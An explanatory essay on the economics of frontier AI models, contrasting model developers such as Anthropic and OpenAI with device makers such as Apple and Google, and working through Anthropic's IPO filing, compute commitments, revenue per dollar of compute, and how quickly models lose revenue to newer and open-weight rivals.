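# Why AI model developers and device makers face different incentives to build the best model

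## What do model developers and device makers each sell?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, software code or instructions for other software in response to a request. A company trains one by running a very large calculation over text and other data, then runs the finished model each time somebody makes a request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, make their money by selling access to models they train themselves. Apple makes its money by selling iPhones, Macs and other devices, along with services that run on them, such as the App Store and iCloud. Apple also offers AI, mainly through its assistant Siri, but does not sell Siri separately.

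Model developers sell the model itself, so a rival's better model threatens their whole business. The model is only one input to a device maker's product, so the company has to work out when it must build the best model itself and when it can buy one.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model developer is a company that trains frontier models and earns most of its revenue by selling access to them. A platform company controls a product through which others reach users, such as an operating system, an app store, a cloud or a social network. A device maker is a platform company that earns its revenue mainly from hardware and the services sold on it.

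### One request, from the phone to the data centre

Suppose an iPhone owner asks Siri to find a hotel confirmation in her mail, check the dates against her calendar and draft a message to a friend in the same city. The operating system, iOS, receives the request and controls access to all three apps. Where the request goes next depends on how hard it is. Apple has a family of five models, custom-built with Google, and two of them run on the phone. The smaller has 3 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The larger has 20 billion, but the phone keeps the full model in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. It still needs Apple's most capable chips. An answer computed on the phone costs Apple almost nothing, because the owner has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity.

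The phone sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed so that no one, including Apple, keeps the user's data. Two of the system's three models, a general-purpose one and one that creates and edits images, run on Apple's own chips. The hotel request probably belongs to the hardest class, "agentic tool use", in which a model operates several pieces of software in sequence. Apple uses its most capable model for that class, and runs it in Google's data centres on chips from NVIDIA, the main supplier of AI processors. NVIDIA says these are its Blackwell GPUs. Google hosts the machines but does not control what runs on them. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company's devices will trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved.

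The payments follow the same path but happen at different times. The user pays nothing for the request because she paid Apple when she bought the phone. Apple uses such income to pay for its own servers. InfoQ (2026) notes that the financial terms on which Apple gets the Google capacity remain undisclosed. NVIDIA earns its money by selling chips, however many requests they later process. In January, Google and Apple also announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's next models will be based on Gemini, Google's family of models (Google, 2026).

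Suppose the same person opens the Claude app on the same phone. Her request passes through Apple's hardware and operating system but doesn't use Apple's models. It goes to a cloud provider's data centre, where the provider also owns the chips. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among Anthropic's providers. The user pays Anthropic a subscription, and Anthropic pays the cloud provider. If she subscribed through the App Store, Apple keeps a commission. Anthropic doesn't sell phones, so it has to recover the cost of making the model from payments like hers.

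### Training, inference and the cost of one more user

Training is the computation that produces a model, and the developer pays for it before the model brings in any revenue. It is a fixed cost, the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use. Economists call the cost of serving one more request the marginal cost. For most software it is close to zero, so a word processor that sells twice as many copies makes far more than twice the profit. A language model has a higher marginal cost because every answer takes time on an expensive chip.

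The industry measures that use in tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a word with its punctuation. The product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 tokens of input and a 500-token answer costs the customer 3.6 cents at those prices. The cost can be much higher if the model reasons before answering, because it then produces long stretches of working. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) points out that developers bill for these tokens without showing them to the user. With 3,000 tokens of hidden working, the same request costs 15.6 cents.

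When is a model worth training at all? *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of automation, gives the condition in one line. Write *p* for the price of a unit of usage, *c* for the marginal cost of supplying it, *U* for all the usage the developer expects over the model's life (with later usage counting for less) and *F* for the training cost. The supplier trains the model if

(*p* − *c*) × *U* ≥ *F*.

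The margin on each unit, multiplied by the number of units (*U*), has to cover the one-time cost. To see how much depends on *U*, suppose training costs $1 billion, each user pays $240 a year, serving each user costs $40 a year, and the model lasts one year.

| Users | Training cost per user | Serving cost per user | Total cost per user | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $40 | $1,040 | −$800 million |
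| 5 million | $200 | $40 | $240 | zero |
| 50 million | $20 | $40 | $60 | +$9 billion |

The rows differ only in how many customers share the cost of training the same model, and that difference is enough to turn a heavy loss into a large profit. A developer therefore has a strong reason to want the customers who now use a competitor's model. The example also makes the business look better than it may be, because it includes only one training run. If rivals force the developer to replace the model every year, it must spend the $1 billion every year.

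Apple cannot satisfy the same inequality with Siri. Users pay nothing per request, so *p* is zero, the margin is negative, and each extra request adds to the loss. A device maker therefore has to earn its return from selling phones or services.

The constant marginal cost in this condition is a simplification. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis of the cost of inference, distinguishes full cost from marginal cost, which people often confuse. Full cost includes amortisation, which spreads the hardware's purchase price over its years of use, while marginal cost excludes it. A company deciding whether to buy chips should look at full cost, but one that already owns them and cannot get its money back can keep selling profitably at any price above marginal cost. Owners of older, paid-off machines can therefore undercut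 a newcomer who is still paying for theirs. Idle chips lose value just as busy ones do, so a company that runs a model on its own hardware saves money only if it has enough requests to keep the hardware working.

### What gross margin and capital expenditure leave out

Apple (2026) reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the quarter that ended in September, with a gross margin of 47.9 percent. This means that about $52 of every $100 in revenue went to the direct cost of supplying its products and services, and about $48 was left for research, administration, tax and profit.

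Inference is most of the direct cost of selling answers. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* concludes that a product becomes fragile as the inference cost of a query approaches the revenue from it. But a high gross margin doesn't prove that a model business is healthy. Gross margin is 83 percent in every row of the table above, including the row with an $800 million loss, because it counts only direct costs, and training isn't one. Real accounts show the same split. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on serving tokens to customers and, according to Kahn, $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for researching and developing future models.

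Capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, also needs care because it includes what a company buys but leaves out much of what it rents. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in those six months, while it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The buildings and chips are on other companies' balance sheets, so Anthropic would look like a small spender if AI companies were compared by capital expenditure alone. Compute commitments are a better guide. These are contracts to pay for future compute (chips and data-centre capacity), often whether or not the company uses it. The balance between renting and owning can also change, and Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion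 on compute*, reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres.

### By the token, by subscription, by licence or in a bundle

Selling by the token suits businesses that build the model into their own software, because the customer's bill and the developer's cost both follow usage. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, and 10% more to guarantee that inference happens inside the United States. It also sells the model through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these companies both supply Anthropic's computers and distribute its product.

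A subscription charges a flat fee for a period. This makes budgeting easier for the subscriber but shifts risk onto the developer, because someone who uses the model a hundred times as much as another subscriber pays the same fee and costs far more to serve. Developers can contain that risk with usage limits and more expensive plans. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on several plans, from Pro for individuals to Enterprise for large organisations.

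Under a licence, another company obtains the right to build on a model and puts the result in its own product. Apple's agreement with Google is the best-known case. Less exclusive supply is common as well, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) analyses a market in which one provider serves two competing firms. Each firm pays for inference and for fine-tuning, which is further training on the firm's own data. The quality of firm *i*'s product is

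*q*ᵢ = α + *V*ᵢ,

where α is the quality of the underlying model and *V*ᵢ is what fine-tuning adds for that firm. Both competitors receive the same α. A better base model improves both products equally, so it gives neither firm an edge over the other, and each has to win customers through *V*ᵢ or through something outside the equation altogether. A phone maker has a good deal outside the equation: the hardware, the operating system, the apps, the data already on the device. This is the simplest reason why a company might be content to buy the same model as its competitors. It does assume that the provider really does sell everyone the same quality.

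A model sold as part of a bundle has no price of its own. Siri comes with the phone, and AI-written answers come with Google Search. Economists call such a model a complement, a product that makes another product more valuable, as petrol stations do for cars. In Apple's results, the chief executive, John Ternus, listed "the all-new Siri AI" with the new iPhones and Macs as part of one line-up for the holiday season, in a year when the company's revenue reached $479 billion. If a better Siri persuades someone to buy or keep an iPhone, Apple earns on the iPhone. Since a complement adds this value whoever made it, the seller of the main product gains when good models are cheap and plentiful, but a model developer has reason to fear that outcome.

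### Google at both ends

Model developer and device maker are two ends of a spectrum, and real companies fall at different points along it. Anthropic sells apps directly to consumers as well as tokens to businesses. Apple helps build its models, adapts them to its own chips and runs several of them on its own servers, rather than just installing a finished Google product.

Google is both a model developer and a device maker. It trains Gemini and sells access to it. It runs one of the largest clouds, where it rents computers to Anthropic and hosts Apple's hardest requests. It also owns Android, the operating system on most phones other than iPhones, and sells its own Pixel phones. A single model can therefore affect a large share of the business of its parent company, Alphabet. In the third quarter of 2026, the cloud division took in $30.7 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, according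 to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The services division took in $96.3 billion, including $63.4 billion from search and related revenue. The Gemini app had reached 1 billion users.

Google can set one training bill against income from customers who pay for usage, advertising beside AI-assisted search results, and supplying a rival phone maker. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, made roughly this case to investors in July, when he credited the company's AI investments with "redefining what's possible across every part of our business". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and search revenue might have grown without Gemini. But whether or not he is right about revenue, Google doesn't have to pay to train an existing model again for a second product, although each product still needs its own inference.

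*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses a theoretical model to analyse a merger between an AI developer and the company deploying its technology. The merger removes the licence fee between them, so the combined firm has more to gain from adapting the AI model closely to its product. But in the main version of the analysis, the combined firm is also tied to its own model, even when a newcomer offers one that would be cheaper to adapt. Google benefits from close adaptation on Android, but it also has a strong reason to stay with Gemini if a rival develops a better model. Apple pays an outside supplier and can look for another one when the agreement ends.

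## Where does a model developer's money come from, and where does it go?

Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must file with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. The first version, dated 26 October, covered results through the end of June. A week later the company added third-quarter results, which were less favourable.

Anthropic sold shares in its initial public offering at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 estimated in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. That price briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, or about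 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited, but they are the latest available because the fourth quarter has not ended.

### Customers who pay by use

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as in the first half of 2025. About $13.1 billion (80 percent) came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use, according to Kahn. That share barely changed afterwards; EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives $26.3 billion from usage and $6.9 billion from subscriptions over nine months. Most of the money therefore comes from businesses whose programmers or accountants use Claude at work.

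Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, including about 250 that each brought in more than $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that a group of existing customers now spends about nine times what the same group spent a year earlier.

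Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If the customers from that quarter now spend nine times as much, they account for roughly $12 billion of the $17 billion Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The estimate is crude, because companies calculate retention in different ways, but it suggests that most of the growth came from existing customers using more rather than from new ones. That is good evidence that the product is useful, but it also means that much of the revenue could shrink even if no customers leave.

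Anthropic sells some of its output through other companies' clouds and books those sales gross, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read*. This makes its revenue look larger. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude and the provider keeps $20 (an invented figure). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense, while a company that booked the sale net would record $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but gross booking gives higher revenue per dollar of compute, as long as Anthropic doesn't count the $20 as compute.

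### An operating loss, a positive cash flow and an $80 billion charge

Anthropic's result for those first six months ranges from a gain of $3.9 billion to a loss of $80.7 billion, depending on the measure.

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including compute, staff and sales. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, with a loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter and a profit of $974 million in the second. That profit was the company's first, as Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. In the third quarter it lost $567 million. In its filing, which Rijo quotes, the company attributes this loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charge, it would have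 made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating income, which leaves out the donation charges and staff pay in shares. This was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second, but it fell from 19 to 15 percent of revenue, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Leaving out the donations is reasonable if they don't recur on that scale, but leaving out share pay is more doubtful, since staff would presumably want more cash without it.

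Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable. A company can make a loss and still take in cash because some of its costs, such as shares for employees, are not paid in cash. Renting chips also helped by keeping capital expenditure to $482 million, about 3 percent of revenue. A company that bought its chips outright would have paid for several years of computing in advance. OpenAI also rents nearly all of its hardware, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

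Most of the $80.7 billion net loss comes from revaluing Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion to a company worth $100 billion, and the loan will convert into 1 percent of the company. If the company's value rises to $300 billion before the conversion, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion, and a company that accounts for its notes at market value must record the extra $2 billion as an expense. A rise in the company's value therefore adds to its reported loss, even though it has paid out no money.

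EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts this charge, on notes and similar instruments, at $72.4 billion, or 90 percent of the half-year's net loss. Operations account for only $0.7 billion of the remaining $8.4 billion, and other non-operating items account for the rest. In the third quarter, the charge was $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. Over nine months, it was $94 billion of a $104 billion loss, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

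The charge reflects a real loss to the other shareholders, who own a smaller percentage of the company than they would have if the investors had paid the later price. But it doesn't reduce the money available for chips or salaries. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already, and once notes convert to shares, they produce no further charges of this kind.

### Most of the compute goes to research

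Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half of its operating costs and up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, by Anthropic's estimate, less than a third of the compute spending went to serving Claude's customers and most went to research and development. Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion for serving tokens is 27 percent of the compute bill, which agrees with that estimate.

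His figure of $9.7 billion for research computing is too high, because it exceeds Anthropic's whole compute bill for the period. It is most likely the entire research and development budget, including researchers' pay. Subtracting the $2.4 billion from the $8.9 billion leaves about $6.5 billion for research and other internal use, which is the better estimate of what Anthropic spends on computing for its future models.

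For every $100 of revenue in the first half, Anthropic spent about $15 on computing for customers, $40 on computing for research and other internal use, and $49 on everything else, including salaries and sales. That adds up to $104, so the company had a small operating loss.

A year earlier, serving customers took around 88 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 15 cents now. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers has since risen by 135 percent, so it must have been about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was less than $1.2 billion. Cheaper inference, fuller use of machines and a shift towards more expensive models could each have contributed to the fall in this share, but it is hard to tell from the totals how much each did.

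By contrast, spending on research computing grew about fivefold by the same calculation, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. If Anthropic had not spent that $6.5 billion, it would have made an operating profit of nearly $6 billion instead of a loss, at least for as long as customers remained content with its existing models.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Revenue divided by the total compute bill roughly measures whether sales are keeping up with spending. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that Anthropic's compute spending rose to 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) gives the amount, $9.9 billion, and the second quarter's share, 48 percent. The second quarter's bill can be calculated from that share, and subtracting it from the half-year total gives the first quarter's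 bill.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $0.50 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $5.5 billion | $2.10 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 |

The ratio of revenue to computing spending fell in the third quarter after a steep climb. Anthropic says, and Kahn repeats, that it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing. That was true in the second quarter, but not in the third quarter or in the first half as a whole, when the figure was $1.82.

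Slower growth is part of the reason. Revenue rose by 47 percent in the third quarter, compared with 144 percent in the second, and the dollar increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Price cuts also had a small effect. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the quarter's growth by about $600 million, and adding that back would raise the ratio only from $1.71 to $1.77.

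The price of compute probably mattered more. Of the $9.9 billion, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which it describes as costing "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The ratio would have stayed at its second-quarter level if the third-quarter bill had been about $8.1 billion. Subtracting the $4.9 billion spent on other contracts leaves $3.2 billion for the short-term capacity, so a premium of roughly 55 percent would explain the whole drop, assuming the second-quarter bill included little short-term capacity. Anthropic has not published the premium, but 55 percent is plausible for capacity rented at short notice.

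A lower ratio isn't always bad news, either. Research computing earns nothing until the resulting model goes on sale, so if a developer increases its research before a launch, the ratio will fall at first and may recover later. One weak quarter isn't enough to tell whether this is happening or demand is running out.

### What the published totals count

Anthropic has promised to pay far more for future compute than it has spent so far. The press has reported at least five different totals for these promises, which differ mostly in what they include. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) breaks one total down by supplier, based on a draft of the prospectus. That total includes $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's and over $160 billion for chips from Broadcom, which designs processors. It also includes up to $150 billion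 that Anthropic was still negotiating and had not yet committed to pay.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts with the main partners, of which $389.9 billion is for Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft |
| $567 billion | Forlini | Probably all purchase contracts, without leases that have yet to begin |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh, Kahn | Cloud contracts and chip deals, with up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
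| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, Downing | Rounded totals from the October filing |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease commitments in the November filing, including those signed after September and leases that have yet to begin |

This interpretation of the $567 billion is inferred from arithmetic. Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun, and its commitment to Google's cloud grew by $6.8 billion between the October and November filings. Adding both to $567 billion gives $895.2 billion, almost exactly the November total.

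The November figure is the one to use because it is the company's own latest count, but it leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that fix no dollar amount. Including those contracts would take the total past $1 trillion. About $70 billion of the payments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with almost all the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

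Anthropic could avoid paying some of this, because about $213.8 billion is in arrangements that either carry termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met. The remaining $682 billion or so, 76 percent of the total, has no such terms.

Termination rights can leave a developer committed to much less than a contract's full value. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX, a competing model developer, $1.25 billion a month through 2029, or about $54 billion from June 2026. But Cape Fear Advisors found that the SpaceX contracts carry a 90-day notice period. If Anthropic can give notice at any time, it is committed at any moment to only about three months' payments, or $3.75 billion.

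### Long contracts for compute, short ones for Claude

Anthropic's customers can cut their spending far more easily than Anthropic can. According to Kahn, many of their contracts let them reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which is less than one quarter's revenue. That is about $1.60 for every $100 of the $682 billion in spending that Anthropic cannot easily cancel. Some of the compute contracts are also take-or-pay, so Anthropic must pay even if it doesn't use the machines.

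Why would a company sign such contracts? The third quarter gives part of the answer, because it shows what waiting costs. Suppose that a unit of compute costs *c* if Anthropic reserves it years ahead, whether or not it ends up using it, and *s* if Anthropic rents it at the last minute. Let *P* be the probability that Anthropic will turn out to need it. Reserving costs *c* for certain. Waiting costs *s* only if the need arises, so its average cost is *P* × *s*. Reserving is the cheaper choice if

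*P* > *c* / *s*.

With a 55 percent premium for short-term capacity, *c* / *s* is about 0.65, so Anthropic should reserve any unit it is more than 65 percent likely to need. The threshold is lower if last-minute capacity might not be available at any price, because waiting could then mean turning customers away or training the next model late.

This reasoning works better for 2027 than for 2040. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability of needing a given data centre in 2040, and newer chips may do the same work for much less by then. About half of the $895.4 billion falls after 2030, and for that half Anthropic is betting on the long-run growth of the whole market as well as on its own place in it.

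The near-term bet is easier to check, and it looks achievable. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than the $70 billion it must pay over the next twelve months. To keep earning $1.70 for each dollar of compute, it needs about $119 billion of revenue in that period. Revenue would have to grow by about 24 percent every quarter, half the rate of the third quarter, when growth had already slowed. This calculation is only a guide, because a company's payments and its recorded expenses don't match exactly in any one year.

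The revenue target then rises to nearly $200 billion a year at the same ratio, because commitments from late 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. Williams likewise concludes that Anthropic needs revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending. He thinks it would easily pay for its commitments if growth stayed exponential, but could struggle if demand for products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, is close to saturation.

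Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale has added most of another $81 billion. Together these would cover a little over two years of committed compute payments with no revenue, so a sudden fall in demand would not bankrupt the company quickly. But it would leave Anthropic paying for a lot of idle hardware while rivals with the same problem cut prices to keep their own in use.

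The company is trying to reduce the mismatch on both the customer and supply sides. It offers customers cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, giving up some margin for certainty. It is also building Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. This lowers the cost of each unit of compute but raises the fixed cost that revenue has to cover. Suppliers also carry some of the risk. Dina reports that Broadcom is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal, which means it has promised to step in if the deal's main payer falls short.

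### OpenAI's accounts and the growth of compute spending

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 became public without an official filing. The writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic spent $1.04 in the first half of 2026, but the comparison favors Anthropic because the periods differ. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill alone was twice its revenue.

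Close to half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, which is both its largest supplier of compute and one of its investors. Some of Microsoft's investment therefore came back to it as payment for compute. Anthropic is in a similar position with Google, a shareholder that also holds one of its largest cloud contracts.

The data for 2026 are less complete. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, three times as much as in 2025. That implies it spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 and earned about 80 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August, with Anthropic only a little behind OpenAI. OpenAI's share would then be around $55 billion, or roughly $1.10 per dollar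 of this year's compute. Even allowing for the rough inputs, OpenAI appears to spend considerably more on compute than Anthropic does to earn a similar amount.

OpenAI forecasts that its data-centre capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, though from a smaller base. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compiled figures for Epoch AI showing that it rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has been tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year, it would total about $100 billion over the twelve months from October 2026. The company has already committed to spend $70 billion in those months, and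 Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has signed for.

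## How long does a better model earn money?

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) gives the same figure for the third quarter and describes the business as in a "race against churn". Anthropic therefore may not be able to stay profitable for long by halting development and selling its existing models, even though research takes up most of its computing budget.

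Anthropic was growing so fast that new models would have brought in most of the money even if no customer had given up an old one, so the new models' share of revenue doesn't show how quickly a model loses revenue. The revenue of the older models alone is a better guide. Every model that Anthropic sold in the first quarter of 2026 was at least six months old by the end of September. Those models earned $4.7 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter, all models older than six months earned less than 20 percent of $17.0 billion, or at most $3.4 billion. Their revenue therefore fell by at least 28 percent in two quarters, which implies a half-life (the time it takes revenue to halve) of about a year or less. If new models brought in 90 percent of revenue, the half-life would be only four months.

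Most customers who stopped using the old models probably moved to newer Claude models, since Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled over the same period. So the 80 percent figure mostly measures how fast customers upgrade. A company considering whether to stop developing new models would need to know how fast customers would leave if it had nothing newer to sell, which is harder to observe.

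The third quarter is a partial test, because customers liked Anthropic's newer models less. Mowshowitz reports that people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, that Anthropic's data-retention rules caused problems for its stronger Fable model, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35 percent within the quarter after it launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to a news report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent. A few months with less popular models slowed its growth but did not make customers leave in large numbers. Some of the slowdown may also have been seasonal.

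### The same work gets cheaper

Customers who are happy with an old model still have a reason to switch, because the price of the same performance keeps falling. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six benchmarks (standard tests). Based on fitted trends, the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. At the median rate, the price halves about every nine weeks. The cost of a finished job has probably fallen more slowly, because newer models often reason at length and use more tokens.

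More recent prices also support this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone with the hardware can run because their developers publish the parameters. In August, one open-weight model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and cost 30 percent of Fable's list price. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three months. Mozilla favours open software, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the prices and scores are public.

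Anthropic's own prices have fallen far less. The $600 million that Nolan reported it lost to price cuts and discounts in the third quarter is about 3 percent of what its revenue would otherwise have been. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic's customers move to newer, more capable models at similar prices. A developer can keep its average price fairly steady while the price of any particular ability falls sharply, as long as it keeps releasing something better. If it stops, it has to compete with everyone else who can now do the same work.

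### Two to six months behind

Open-weight models put the most pressure on older products. Any cloud company with suitable chips can offer one, and competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Meta's Llama-2-70B, released in 2023, was the first open model to approach the frontier, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American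 open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

These lags grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leading proprietary model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The same dates show how long each Anthropic model stayed ahead of open-weight competitors. Fable 5.1 stayed ahead for about two months, and Fable 5 for at most 148 days, because Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it too. Raschka points out that developers may reach these scores earlier with private models, but a private model earns nothing from customers, so release dates are the right ones to use.

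Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index, and a gap in score about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also varies from model to model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models, puts DeepSeek V3 nearly ten months behind in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came out a month later and was little more than four months behind by Raschka's measure. These two figures come from different indices, but a single release can evidently remove much of the gap.

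Benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and such a model will do worse on unfamiliar work. A business whose tasks don't resemble any public test may find that the cheaper open model is further behind than its scores suggest.

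### What it costs a customer to leave

A program that uses Claude sends text over the internet and gets text back, so a programmer can point it at another model in minutes. Most of the work comes afterwards, when somebody has to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, test the new model on past cases, and get approval from the security and legal departments.

PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (June 2026) argues that these costs outlast any lead on benchmarks, which it expects to halve every six to twelve months. It puts Claude Code's share of the enterprise coding market at 54 percent. Companies have built the tool into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software, so switching to a rival would take more than replacing the underlying model.

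That is plausible for Claude Code but less so for the models themselves, because customers upgrade quickly. They have to retest their software even when they move from one Claude model to the next, so if most do this within months, testing can't be very expensive. The remaining obstacles to leaving are the contract, the security review and the tools built around the model, and many of Anthropic's contracts let customers leave at short notice.

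Switching suppliers is also more worthwhile for customers with larger bills. Suppose switching would take $200,000 of staff time and the alternative costs 30 percent as much as Claude. A customer spending $1 million a year would save $700,000 a year and recover the cost in less than four months. One spending $100,000 would save $70,000 a year and need almost three years, by which time both models would be obsolete. Large customers usually have more software to convert, which narrows the difference, but they can also afford staff whose job is to look for savings. Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic over $1 million in a year.

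Some customers were looking for savings before the summer. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". It also cites a consultant's account of a company that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Neither the quote nor the anecdote shows how customers in general behave. Anthropic's retention figure, a ninefold rise in existing customers' spending, does not suggest that they were cutting back because of prices.

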